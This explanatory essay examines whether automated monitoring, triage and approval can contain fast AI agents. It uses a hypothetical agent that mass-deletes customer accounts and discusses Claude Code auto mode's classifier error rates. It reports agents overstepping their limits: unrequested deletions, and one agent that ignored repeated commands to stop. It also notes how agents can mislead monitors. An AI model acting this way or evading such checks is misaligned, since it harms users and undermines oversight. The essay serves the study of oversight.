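# Can automated monitoring keep pace with fast AI systems?

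## What has to happen between a harmful action and its correction?

Automated monitoring is the use of software to watch what another system does and to report, stop or reverse harmful actions. Computer security teams and financial exchanges have relied on it for years. AI agents are AI systems that run commands, change files or spend money to pursue a goal that a user has set, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result. Automated monitoring matters to AI safety because these agents can do damage faster than people can notice it. One response to this concern is that AI also speeds up detection and repair, so the time between an error and its correction need not grow. Whether that is right depends on what has to happen in that time, and detection is only part of it.

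In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer gives an AI agent access to its servers. At 14:00, an engineer asks the agent to clear out inactive test accounts, meaning the dummy accounts developers create to try out the website. The agent interprets the instruction as covering every account without an order in the past year, about 400,000 in all, most of which belong to real customers. It starts deleting 3,000 records a minute. The agent is not pursuing a harmful goal or concealing its actions, and would describe the job accurately if asked. The stages from a harmful action to its correction, called the response chain, are recording, detection, triage, decision, containment and recovery.

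### From the first deletion to the last repair

The database logs every deletion, and once a minute a program copies the new entries to the server where the security tools run. Such logs are one kind of telemetry, the records of activity that a monitor reads. Other kinds include network data and the order messages on a stock exchange. Recording is automatic once somebody has switched it on, but copying the logs takes time. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to transfer logs constantly to a small number of servers, because every later stage uses them.

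At 14:02 a monitoring program detects far more deletions than on a normal afternoon and raises an alert. By then, 6,000 records have gone. Detection is measured by two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. A monitor that raised an alert at every deletion would miss no harmful ones, but staff would get too many alerts to check. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an incident response system for AI agents. In its browser tests, the agent caused 47 incidents and the system detected 44, a miss rate of about 6%. The system raised no false alarms in 35 harmless tasks, but the agent failed to complete 27 of them, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

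The retailer's alert joins a queue with several hundred others for triage, the sorting of alerts to decide which deserve attention first. An analyst reaches it at 14:25, by which time the agent has deleted 75,000 records. Nelson and colleagues assume that there are too many raw events for people to view, and recommend software that filters them down to a manageable number. AI companies have to filter very selectively. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites figures from Anthropic, whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Automated filtering and AI-written summaries come before people choose which transcripts to review, so the other flags are not simply ignored. But whether a person ever sees a given flag depends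 on how well the software ranks it.

The analyst can see a mass deletion but cannot tell whether somebody ordered it. Companies purge old data on purpose, the agent has valid access, and an instruction does exist, but the engineer who wrote it is in a meeting. Cutting the agent off would also halt the refunds it is processing, and the analyst is not sure who has the authority to do that, or whether an analyst does. The decision comes at 14:40, after 120,000 deletions. Such delays come from a lack of knowledge and permission, and a faster computer does not provide either unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Nelson and colleagues therefore want a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service for themselves.

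Containment means stopping harmful activity from continuing or spreading, before any repair. At 14:42 the analyst revokes the agent's credentials, and the deletions stop at 126,000. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists other containment steps, including killing a process, freezing an account and taking a machine off the network. Software can take many of these steps unaided, and Nelson and colleagues suggest letting it do so for some kinds of incident while staff can still act by hand. Containment can still take a long time if the agent has started helper programs under other credentials, or if deletions are waiting in a queue that nobody thinks to empty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the broader concern that emergency kill switches may not work well on AI agents.

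Recovery means repairing the damage. The retailer's last backup dates from 02:00. Rolling back the whole database, or returning it to that earlier state, would restore the lost accounts but erase every order placed since then. So the staff extract only the missing records, check the backup for corruption, and test the result before customers can log in again, which takes until the following afternoon. That would be quick by current standards. When NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two, but Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

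### Noticed, stopped, undone

Someone who says that monitoring keeps pace with AI may mean that harm is noticed early, is stopped early, or can be undone. The retailer noticed the harm after two minutes, stopped the agent after 42, and took a day to repair most of the damage.

Records of real failures support treating detection, time to intervene, successful intervention and repair as separate steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern what happens after something has gone wrong. In some incidents, nobody notices the error before it affects other actions or people. For example, a coding agent wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the flaw went out in more than 170 apps. In others, the error is visible but leaves no time to act, as when Apple's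 notification service announced the result of a darts final before the players had met. Sometimes a person tries to intervene and fails, as when an agent kept deleting a user's email despite repeated commands to stop. Some harm is also hard to undo, as when Microsoft removed a false and defamatory Copilot answer and it was back after three days. Wang and colleagues at first treated the missing chance to intervene and the failed intervention as one category, but split it because what the people involved could have done differed between the two. The counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they cannot show how common each failure is in practice.

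A fast first alert is evidence about only the first of the three meanings. Suppose the retailer buys a monitor that raises the alarm within one second, but every later stage takes as long as before. The number of records lost equals the deletion rate multiplied by the time to containment, and 40 of the original 42 minutes came after the alert, so the loss falls only from 126,000 records to about 120,000.

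The tests by Xiao and colleagues show more starkly that a system can detect harm without being able to undo it. When their system monitored an agent that writes and runs code, its checks took 6.9 seconds on average. It detected all eight deletions of sensitive files and all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but it could reverse none of them. In 18 of the 25 categories of risky code task, Xiao and colleagues treated the harm as irreversible and judged the system on whether it could write a rule to prevent a repetition. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but such a rule protects only against later harm.

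Stopping an action early does not guarantee that anyone can reverse it, either. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist; whoever is responsible must be able to write that state back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The retailer's 02:00 backup lacks whatever customers changed that morning, so the first requirement fails in part. If the website automatically emailed customers that their accounts were closed, the third fails as well. The retailer can then apologise and send vouchers, which Waghmare and Sufi would class as compensation rather than restoration. Many agent systems cannot even attempt restoration. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability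 of all, and rarer still for effects outside the system, such as payments.

Published measures of speed also start and stop at different stages, so a good figure on one may not mean a good figure on another. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. The scoring guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* times containment from when the responding agent becomes aware of the harm, so it leaves out any delay before that. Breakout time measures how quickly an attacker moves from the first machine to a second, which is how long defenders have before the intrusion spreads. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. A team that opens its alerts after 25 minutes, like the retailer's, would have four minutes left to act in the average case and would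 be too late in the fastest.

### Where the monitor stands and what it can see

The retailer used an after-the-fact monitor, which reviews actions once they have been carried out. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. It could have held the first deletion at 14:00 until the engineer confirmed what "inactive test accounts" meant, leaving nothing to contain or restore. The system built by Xiao and colleagues does both. It checks for harm after each completed step, and once it finds an incident, it writes a rule that screens the agent's later plans before they run, so it can block later harm, but only after the first incident has occurred.

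*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is insufficient and calls for intervention in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step. But the agent then has to wait for a person to answer. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds, and a company that sees such a figure has an obvious motive to remove the prompts. To reduce the delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding the risky action while the agent continues with whatever does not depend on it.

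A blocking monitor also has to judge correctly. If the retailer's monitor were itself a language model, it might interpret "inactive test accounts" the same way the agent did and approve every deletion. This would be a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the monitor tends to miss for the same reason the monitored system tends to make it. Making the monitor faster would not fix this. A simple program that counts deletions cannot make this mistake because it doesn't interpret the instruction, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a mistaken mass deletion from a planned one.

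All of this assumes that the monitor receives the telemetry. Coverage is the share of activity that any monitor receives data on. If the agent had been working on an old server whose logs were not sent to a monitor, no alert would have come at 14:02 or at any other time, and the retailer would have learned of the problem from customers who could not log in. Slow detection and absent coverage can look alike because people find out late in both cases, but a faster monitor fixes only slow detection. Coverage also affects how to interpret a miss rate. If a monitor receives data on half of all harmful actions and misses 6% of those, it misses 53% of the total.

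Network intrusions show the effect at scale. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's investigations during 2025, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who settle in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the outside world and typically lack standard telemetry. The true median is probably somewhat longer, since the figure can include only intruders who were eventually found.

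### Why slow work left time for correction

A clerk who misread the retailer's instruction in the same way and deleted three records a minute by hand would have removed 126 accounts by 14:42. Reaching 126,000 would take 700 hours, more than four months of full working days, and in that time customers would complain, a colleague would ask about the odd task, and a manager would look at the figures. This delay was a by-product of manual work that nobody had designed as a safeguard, but regulators depended on it too. An examiner who visits a lender every quarter can catch clerks who are wrongly refusing loans while most of the year's applications are still to come, whereas software that decides them all overnight has finished before the first complaint arrives. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study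 of control in machines and living things, observes that people may in theory be free to criticise a machine, yet their criticism may come long after it has ceased to matter. Wiener's remedy was that human understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance. He did not think that slowness was enough, however. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the machines on any day in those six months, but lacked the information that would have shown a reason to.

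## Why might monitoring speed up as much as action does?

The argument that monitoring can keep pace starts from AI's ability to quickly supply the kind of information that Wiener's factory owner lacked. Finding a harmful action in the telemetry and working out what caused it and how far it has spread are both information processing, which AI speeds up. The people who run a monitor can also use the same AI as attackers or the operators of the system it watches. So if an agent starts working ten times faster, the response to its mistakes can come ten times faster too. The agent then does ten times as much harm per minute for a tenth as long, so the total harm stays the same.

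Most of the people who make this argument work in computer security, where the fast system belongs to an attacker. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the US think tank CNAS, that malicious programs often spread through a network while staff are still reading the first alerts, and expects AI to help defenders match the speed of automated attacks. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, wrote in SC Media after the Hugging Face intrusion that defence has to run as fast as the attack. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout agrees in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, but warns that in a hospital or an industrial plant a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. Both men's companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress speed. But the British government has taken up the idea too, and its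 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national "Cyber Shield". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time, and Computer Weekly reports that these may not always need a person to intervene.

### The defender's home advantage

Defenders also have some advantages that do not depend on AI, and AI may increase them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and asks how AI would change each. Defenders design their network, choose what it records, and can watch almost any part of it without hiding. An intruder has to use the victim's computing power or exchange data with an outside machine, and either can reveal the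 intrusion. A defender can easily run a large model over a gigabyte of software to find flaws, while an intruder would risk detection by scanning it on the spot or sending it elsewhere.

Automated monitors also don't get tired. Lohn notes that security teams usually cut their logs down to what people can manage, which discards data that might have been useful. AI can read more of that data, and it can do so overnight for small firms that can't afford a night shift.

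Defenders can do a lot of the work before anything goes wrong. Lohn suggests preparing network configurations for different levels of alert. Once defenders have automated the switch between them, it takes effect just as fast on a person's command as on an AI's. Defenders can also slow attackers down, as websites do when they lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November 2026 the NCSC recommended limiting how many requests an account can make and setting tripwires, such as fake credentials left where no legitimate user would go. Tripwires give early warning and waste an attacking agent's time.

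Defenders' knowledge of their own systems is more doubtful. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his staff put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. The owners knew which technologies they had meant to use, but his staff found out which ones were in use.

### Does the same AI help both sides equally?

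Diagnosis is information processing, but the telemetry does not always contain the necessary information. The retailer's analyst could not tell from the logs whether somebody had ordered the deletions, and reading the logs faster would not have helped. Lohn adds that under signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, there are limits to what any observer can distinguish from normal activity. A faster monitor would still miss an attacker who stays below such a limit.

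Defenders also have more to process. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that an attacker's problems are largely technical. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon means that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as its malware making contact from the victim's machine, and automated tools work well with such signals. Defensive work often lacks them. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, lists what a defending AI has to do: sort the alerts, find where the intruder is and what they have taken, choose a remedy and check that it worked, all without causing an outage or breaking the law. So even if both sides run the same model, the defender's job may speed up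 less than the attacker's.

The essay also calls language models one of the slowest forms of automation. It estimates that a model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage a text as long as the essay itself. That estimate is probably too high, because it uses the speed at which models write, and they read much faster. Even four and a half minutes is much shorter than the 23 minutes that the retailer's alert spent in a queue.

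Defenders cannot always use the AI models available to them. Engadget's *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways* observes that they have access to the same models as attackers, and in some cases to more advanced ones that the public cannot get. But Mytton recounts that the commercial models Hugging Face first tried for its investigation refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. The company had to run another model on its own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the lack of standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools makes them hard to adopt in sectors that depend on reliability, and that attackers do not have this problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organisations that adopt new technology late and may have to face AI-assisted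 attackers with staff who have no AI assistance.

Some of the attackers' advantage may be temporary. Kevin Mandia, who founded the AI security company Armadin, expects "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two" while defenders catch up, AFCEA reports. A company that monitors its own agents is also in a better position than a hospital that faces criminals, because it chose to deploy the agents. It can buy the monitor at the same time and refuse to run the agents without it.

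Specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer, and that the effect of speed depends on which side AI accelerates more. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, warns that AI could tip an already uneven balance completely towards attackers. It also sketches a path to networks that find and repair their own flaws, and describes all of this as speculation. Chismon expects the threat to grow and says, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, that autonomous defence "might struggle to keep up" unless defenders change their approach. The NCSC went further in a December 2026 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

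*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that attackers do not always have the advantage. AI agents attacked and defended live systems in hacking contests. When a defence counted only if it also kept the system running, defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from attackers' success rate at getting in. But a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, and the contests left out the approvals and meetings that slow real defenders down.

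### How much damage the slow stages allow

Even if all those doubts are wrong and AI speeds up detection and diagnosis exactly as much as it speeds up action, damage can still increase, because the response chain has other stages.

Let an agent do damage at a constant rate r, such as 3,000 deletions a minute, until somebody contains it after a time T. Then:

damage = rT

Now split T into two parts. M is the time that goes on stages machines can speed up, such as reading logs and ranking alerts. H is the time that goes on stages that take as long as they always did. If AI makes the agent act a times faster, the rate rises to ar. If it makes the machine stages m times faster, the time falls to M/m + H. Dividing the new damage by the old gives the change in damage:

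a(M/m + H) / (M + H)

The original rate r cancels out, so it makes no difference how fast the agent was to begin with.

Suppose a two-hour response chain has M = 90 minutes and H = 30 minutes, and AI speeds up both the agent and the machine stages ten times. The 90 minutes shrink to 9 and the 30 stay the same, so containment takes 39 minutes instead of 120. But the agent now does ten times as much damage per minute, so the company loses 10 × 39/120 = 3.25 times as much as before, even though it responds about three times as fast.

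| Speed-up of the agent (a) | Speed-up of machine stages (m) | Fixed stages (H) | Time to containment | Damage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 min | 120 min | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 min | 39 min | 3.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 min | 30.9 min | 2.58 |
| 10 | unlimited | 30 min | 30 min | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 min | 12 min | 1 |

A better monitor alone cannot close the gap. To keep damage at its old level, the company would have to contain an agent that is ten times faster in a tenth of the time, or 12 minutes, but the fixed stages (H) take 30. Even if the monitor detected and diagnosed everything instantly, the damage would be 2.5 times the old level. Because H is a quarter of the original chain, instant machine stages could compensate for an agent up to four times faster. This is the same limit as Amdahl's law in computer engineering: if a quarter of a program's running time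 cannot be reduced, improving the rest can make the program at most four times faster. Damage returns to its old level only if H shrinks as well. If H falls from 30 minutes to 3, in proportion to the other stages, containment takes 12 minutes and the damage is the same as before.

MalwareTech makes the same point about products that use AI to triage security alerts. If a company takes 30 minutes to shut an intruder out, one minute more than the average breakout time, a human attacker can still beat its response, even if the AI triages alerts in milliseconds. The essay also doubts that attackers are adopting AI at scale. That doubt was more plausible in September 2026 than in November, when the NCSC was responding to a surge in automated attack tools, but the argument about response time holds whatever makes attackers fast.

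The value of *a* is also debatable, because attackers have fixed stages of their own. Lohn points out that if any part of a campaign stays slow, the whole campaign stays slow. Withers describes cyberattacks as quick to execute but slow to prepare, with the most sophisticated ones taking months to plan. AI that shortens the planning would lead to more attacks but would not raise the rate of damage once an attack is under way. A defender may also be able to cap *a*. If the retailer's database limits deletions to 3,000 records a minute, *a* is 1 however fast the agent gets. With *a* at 1 and the response chain down to 39 minutes, damage would fall by about two thirds.

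### What the fixed half hour is made of

Much of H is waiting for permission. Lohn notes that security staff may need approval from users or senior managers before they can stop a program or wipe a machine. Lohn also notes that when these approvals determine how quickly defenders respond, faster technology helps attackers more than defenders. MalwareTech adds that the team that spots an intruder often doesn't control the remedy. It declares an incident, other departments meet to discuss it, and the process can take days.

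Hardly any of that time is work, so machines could save most of it if people gave permission in advance. Google's engineers reached this view about ordinary breakdowns. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, from Google's book on keeping services running, calls a system "fundamentally flawed" if a person has to read an email and decide whether to act. O'Reilly's *The Evolution of Automation at Google* says it makes no sense to have a person press a button to move traffic away from a failing server. It also says that automatic procedures sometimes make a bad situation worse, and so recommends limiting them to well-defined problems. A mass deletion that somebody may or may not have ordered is a much less well-defined problem than a failed server.

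Some security alerts are nearly as clear as a failed server. MalwareTech gives the example of a program that copies stored passwords, which rarely happens by accident, and argues that software should cut that machine off and lock the account at once, since the company can always reconnect a machine later. Chismon is more cautious, arguing that a firewall rule that breaks the business does the same harm as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to judge each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility before they automate it. On this view, part of H is deliberate, and a company that removes it reduces the damage from attackers but takes on a new risk of harming itself.

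AI can shorten H without taking any decisions. Chismon wants research into whether AI could prove beforehand that an action is safe, for instance by going through traffic logs to show that the organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. With that proof, a manager could approve a new firewall rule in a minute, or approve it a week in advance.

Contacting other organisations is harder to speed up. If the retailer's agent had also been changing records at a payment company, the retailer would have had to find the right person there and persuade them to act. The Cyber Shield plan proposes that agents belonging to separate organisations share information in real time. The warning would arrive faster, but the payment company would still have to decide whether to believe it and go through its own approvals. Agreeing in advance who may ask whom to block what would probably save more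 time than sending messages faster.

Physical work is another limit. If somebody has to drive to a pumping station to disconnect a controller, AI can't shorten the drive, and only a remote switch installed earlier would have avoided it. Lohn mentions a less obvious limit. If users will accept only one restart a day, a repair that needs a restart may have to wait, however quickly AI wrote it.

A half-hour review also becomes less useful as the events around it speed up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that when automated attacks and automated responses interact, defenders may have less time to understand an incident before its effects spread. If a manager takes 30 minutes to approve a response, the situation it was meant for may no longer exist.

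### Damage that spreads and damage that runs out

Damage seldom accumulates at a constant rate. An intruder who controls one machine can use it to reach others, so a late response allows much more damage. Suppose access doubles every 30 minutes. Over the original 120-minute response time, it doubles four times, and one compromised machine becomes 16. If the intruder is ten times faster, access doubles every 3 minutes. Even with the response cut to 39 minutes as before, access doubles 13 times, and one machine becomes 8,192. That is 512 times as many machines as in the original case, whereas the constant-rate formula gave 3.25 times as much damage.

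The condition for parity is the same in both cases, because the number of doublings depends only on speed multiplied by time. A response in 12 minutes again allows four doublings and 16 machines. But with growth, each minute of delay beyond the twelfth exposes far more machines, and each minute saved protects more. So the objection that constant rates are unrealistic is correct, and where access spreads, growth makes the fixed stages matter more.

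Growth cannot go on for long, though, because targets run out. According to MalwareTech, the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Ten minutes at that pace would be about 70 doublings, which would require vastly more computers than have ever existed, so the worm must have started to run out of targets early on. The retailer's agent would have run out too. Of the 42 minutes to containment, about 15 were spent finding out whether the deletion was authorised and who could stop it. If AI had made the agent and all the other stages ten times faster, containment would have come after about 18 minutes. The agent could have deleted about 530,000 accounts in that time, but only 400,000 matched its instruction, and it would have deleted the last of them after 13 minutes. The formula overstates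 the loss here only because it doesn't account for this limit.

Limits that defenders set themselves are more useful. Lohn gives the examples of secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots, all of which restrict how much a cyberattack can achieve. If the retailer's database required a second person's approval for more than 1,000 deletions a day, it could lose at most 1,000 accounts a day without that approval, whatever the values of a, m and H. The drawback is that planned purges would need the second approval too. A limit on quantity also wouldn't help against an agent that publishes a password, because publishing even one does the damage immediately.

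### One target against a whole network

The parity argument also assumes that defenders can afford to use AI everywhere they need it. Withers notes that older automated security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a company could put them on every machine. The most capable AI models are expensive, and they do better the longer they run. If a thorough check costs $100 per server, a company pays $500,000 to check 5,000 servers, while an attacker who checks only ten pays $1,000. By Withers's figures, the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so last year's best model soon becomes cheap enough to use everywhere. But the newest models, which a well-funded attacker will be using, still cost tens of dollars per million tokens of output (a token is about three quarters of a word).

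The usual reply is that an attacker needs to find only one flaw but then has to take many steps, and a monitor can catch any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes both points. If an attack takes ten steps and each independently has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 11% of the time. But with 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through unnoticed is about 90%, and AI makes it easy to try many times. Lohn notes that attempts are not independent in practice, because failed attacks can expose the attacker's tools and infrastructure, and defenders can share what they learn with everyone else. However, the reply works only if the defender acts on early alarms, which leads back to the fixed stages.

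A defender also doesn't need the best model everywhere. A company can run a cheap filter over all activity and send only what looks suspicious to an expensive model. An attacker would then hope to look ordinary to the filter. Lohn's thought experiment shows how little skill this might take. A superior defending AI blocks a million techniques, an inferior attacking AI thinks of a thousand, and the attack succeeds if just one of the thousand is missing from the million.

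A company that monitors its own agents has an easier task than one that watches for intruders, because it has to check what its agents do rather than every place where a stranger might get in. The cost of monitoring therefore rises in proportion to the agents' work. If a monitor adds 5% to the cost of running one agent, it adds about 5% to the cost of running a thousand. Whether that is enough depends on whether a monitor that costs a twentieth as much as the agent can accurately interpret what the agent is doing.

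## Can an automated monitor judge actions before they take effect?

When a blocking monitor stops a harmful action before it runs, the time to containment is zero, so neither the agent's speed nor slow approvals add to the damage. The damage depends on how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Those do as much damage as they would have without the monitor, and faster agents attempt more harmful actions. Suppose a company's agents become ten times as productive and attempt ten times as many harmful actions. If the company adds a monitor that misses 17% of them, 1.7 times as many harmful actions succeed as before. Keeping the number level would require a miss rate of 10%.

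Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a blocking monitor with published error rates. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask permission before running most commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides instead of the user. Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, new interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless a user or employer had chosen otherwise.

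### A quick check, then a slower one

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions reach the classifier. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so these actions skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later, also skip it. The classifier checks most other actions, including web requests, changes to files elsewhere, and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

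The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs at once. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

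The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent can persuasively justify a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. An agent can also mislead the classifier without meaning to. The retailer's agent would have confidently explained that the accounts were inactive. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's commands, because files and web pages can contain text planted by an attacker to manipulate any model that reads it. When Anthropic's engineers included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. When they gave it only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

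Under this design, if an agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or invented it. At the retailer, the classifier would have received the instruction about test accounts and the command to delete every account without a recent order, but not the database output that showed how many accounts there were or whose they were.

Anthropic measured the errors of each stage in March 2026:

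| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Overreach here means the agent was trying to help but attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly two and a half to three times as many harmful actions.

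In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but counted weak evidence as permission. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that such cases cannot be judged from the text of an action alone, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on how much authority the user granted.

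The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic gathered the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Auto mode did much worse in a harder test by Ji and colleagues, which *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites. It missed up to 81% of harmful actions, and 36.8% of all actions fell outside the classifier's scope. The requests in that test were ambiguous about what the agent should change, so the result describes difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

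The classifier has improved since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, which suggests Anthropic had not merely fitted it to the test. The August post does not update the 17% figure for real overreach.

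### Whether people judge better

Before auto mode, a person read each command and clicked a button to approve it. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests according to the March figures and 97% according to the August figures. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99.99% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

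Surveys and incident reports are more direct evidence of fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who carefully review AI-written code often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that people may click "allow" out of habit or a need to keep moving, and warns software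 makers against treating past approvals as a preference.

Anthropic's August post compares human testers with auto mode on the same commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and the reverse happened in six.

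Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the reason testers approved dangerous commands, since even fresh testers approved about five in six. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session, not from following the same people as they tired.

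The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it may not carry over to real work. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product. The comparison also covers only misses, not how many harmless commands either side would have blocked. Most importantly, the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the hard cases in March depended on what the user had meant, which the user knows better than any classifier. The retailer's engineer would have recognised the mistake at once if the request had listed the accounts the agent was about to delete.

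Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode for work on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which would explain some of the difference.

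### Why most flags are false

Harmful actions are rare, which limits how much a flag can reveal. Suppose agents take a million actions and 100 are harmful. With a miss rate of 17%, auto mode catches 83 and lets 17 through. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. That makes about 4,083 flags, of which 83, or 2%, are real. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, the general formula is:

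share of flags that are real = *p*(1 − miss rate) / [*p*(1 − miss rate) + (1 − *p*)(false alarm rate)]

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful actions per million | Stages used | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First only | 93 | 7 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | Both | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
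| 10 | Both | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | Both | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |

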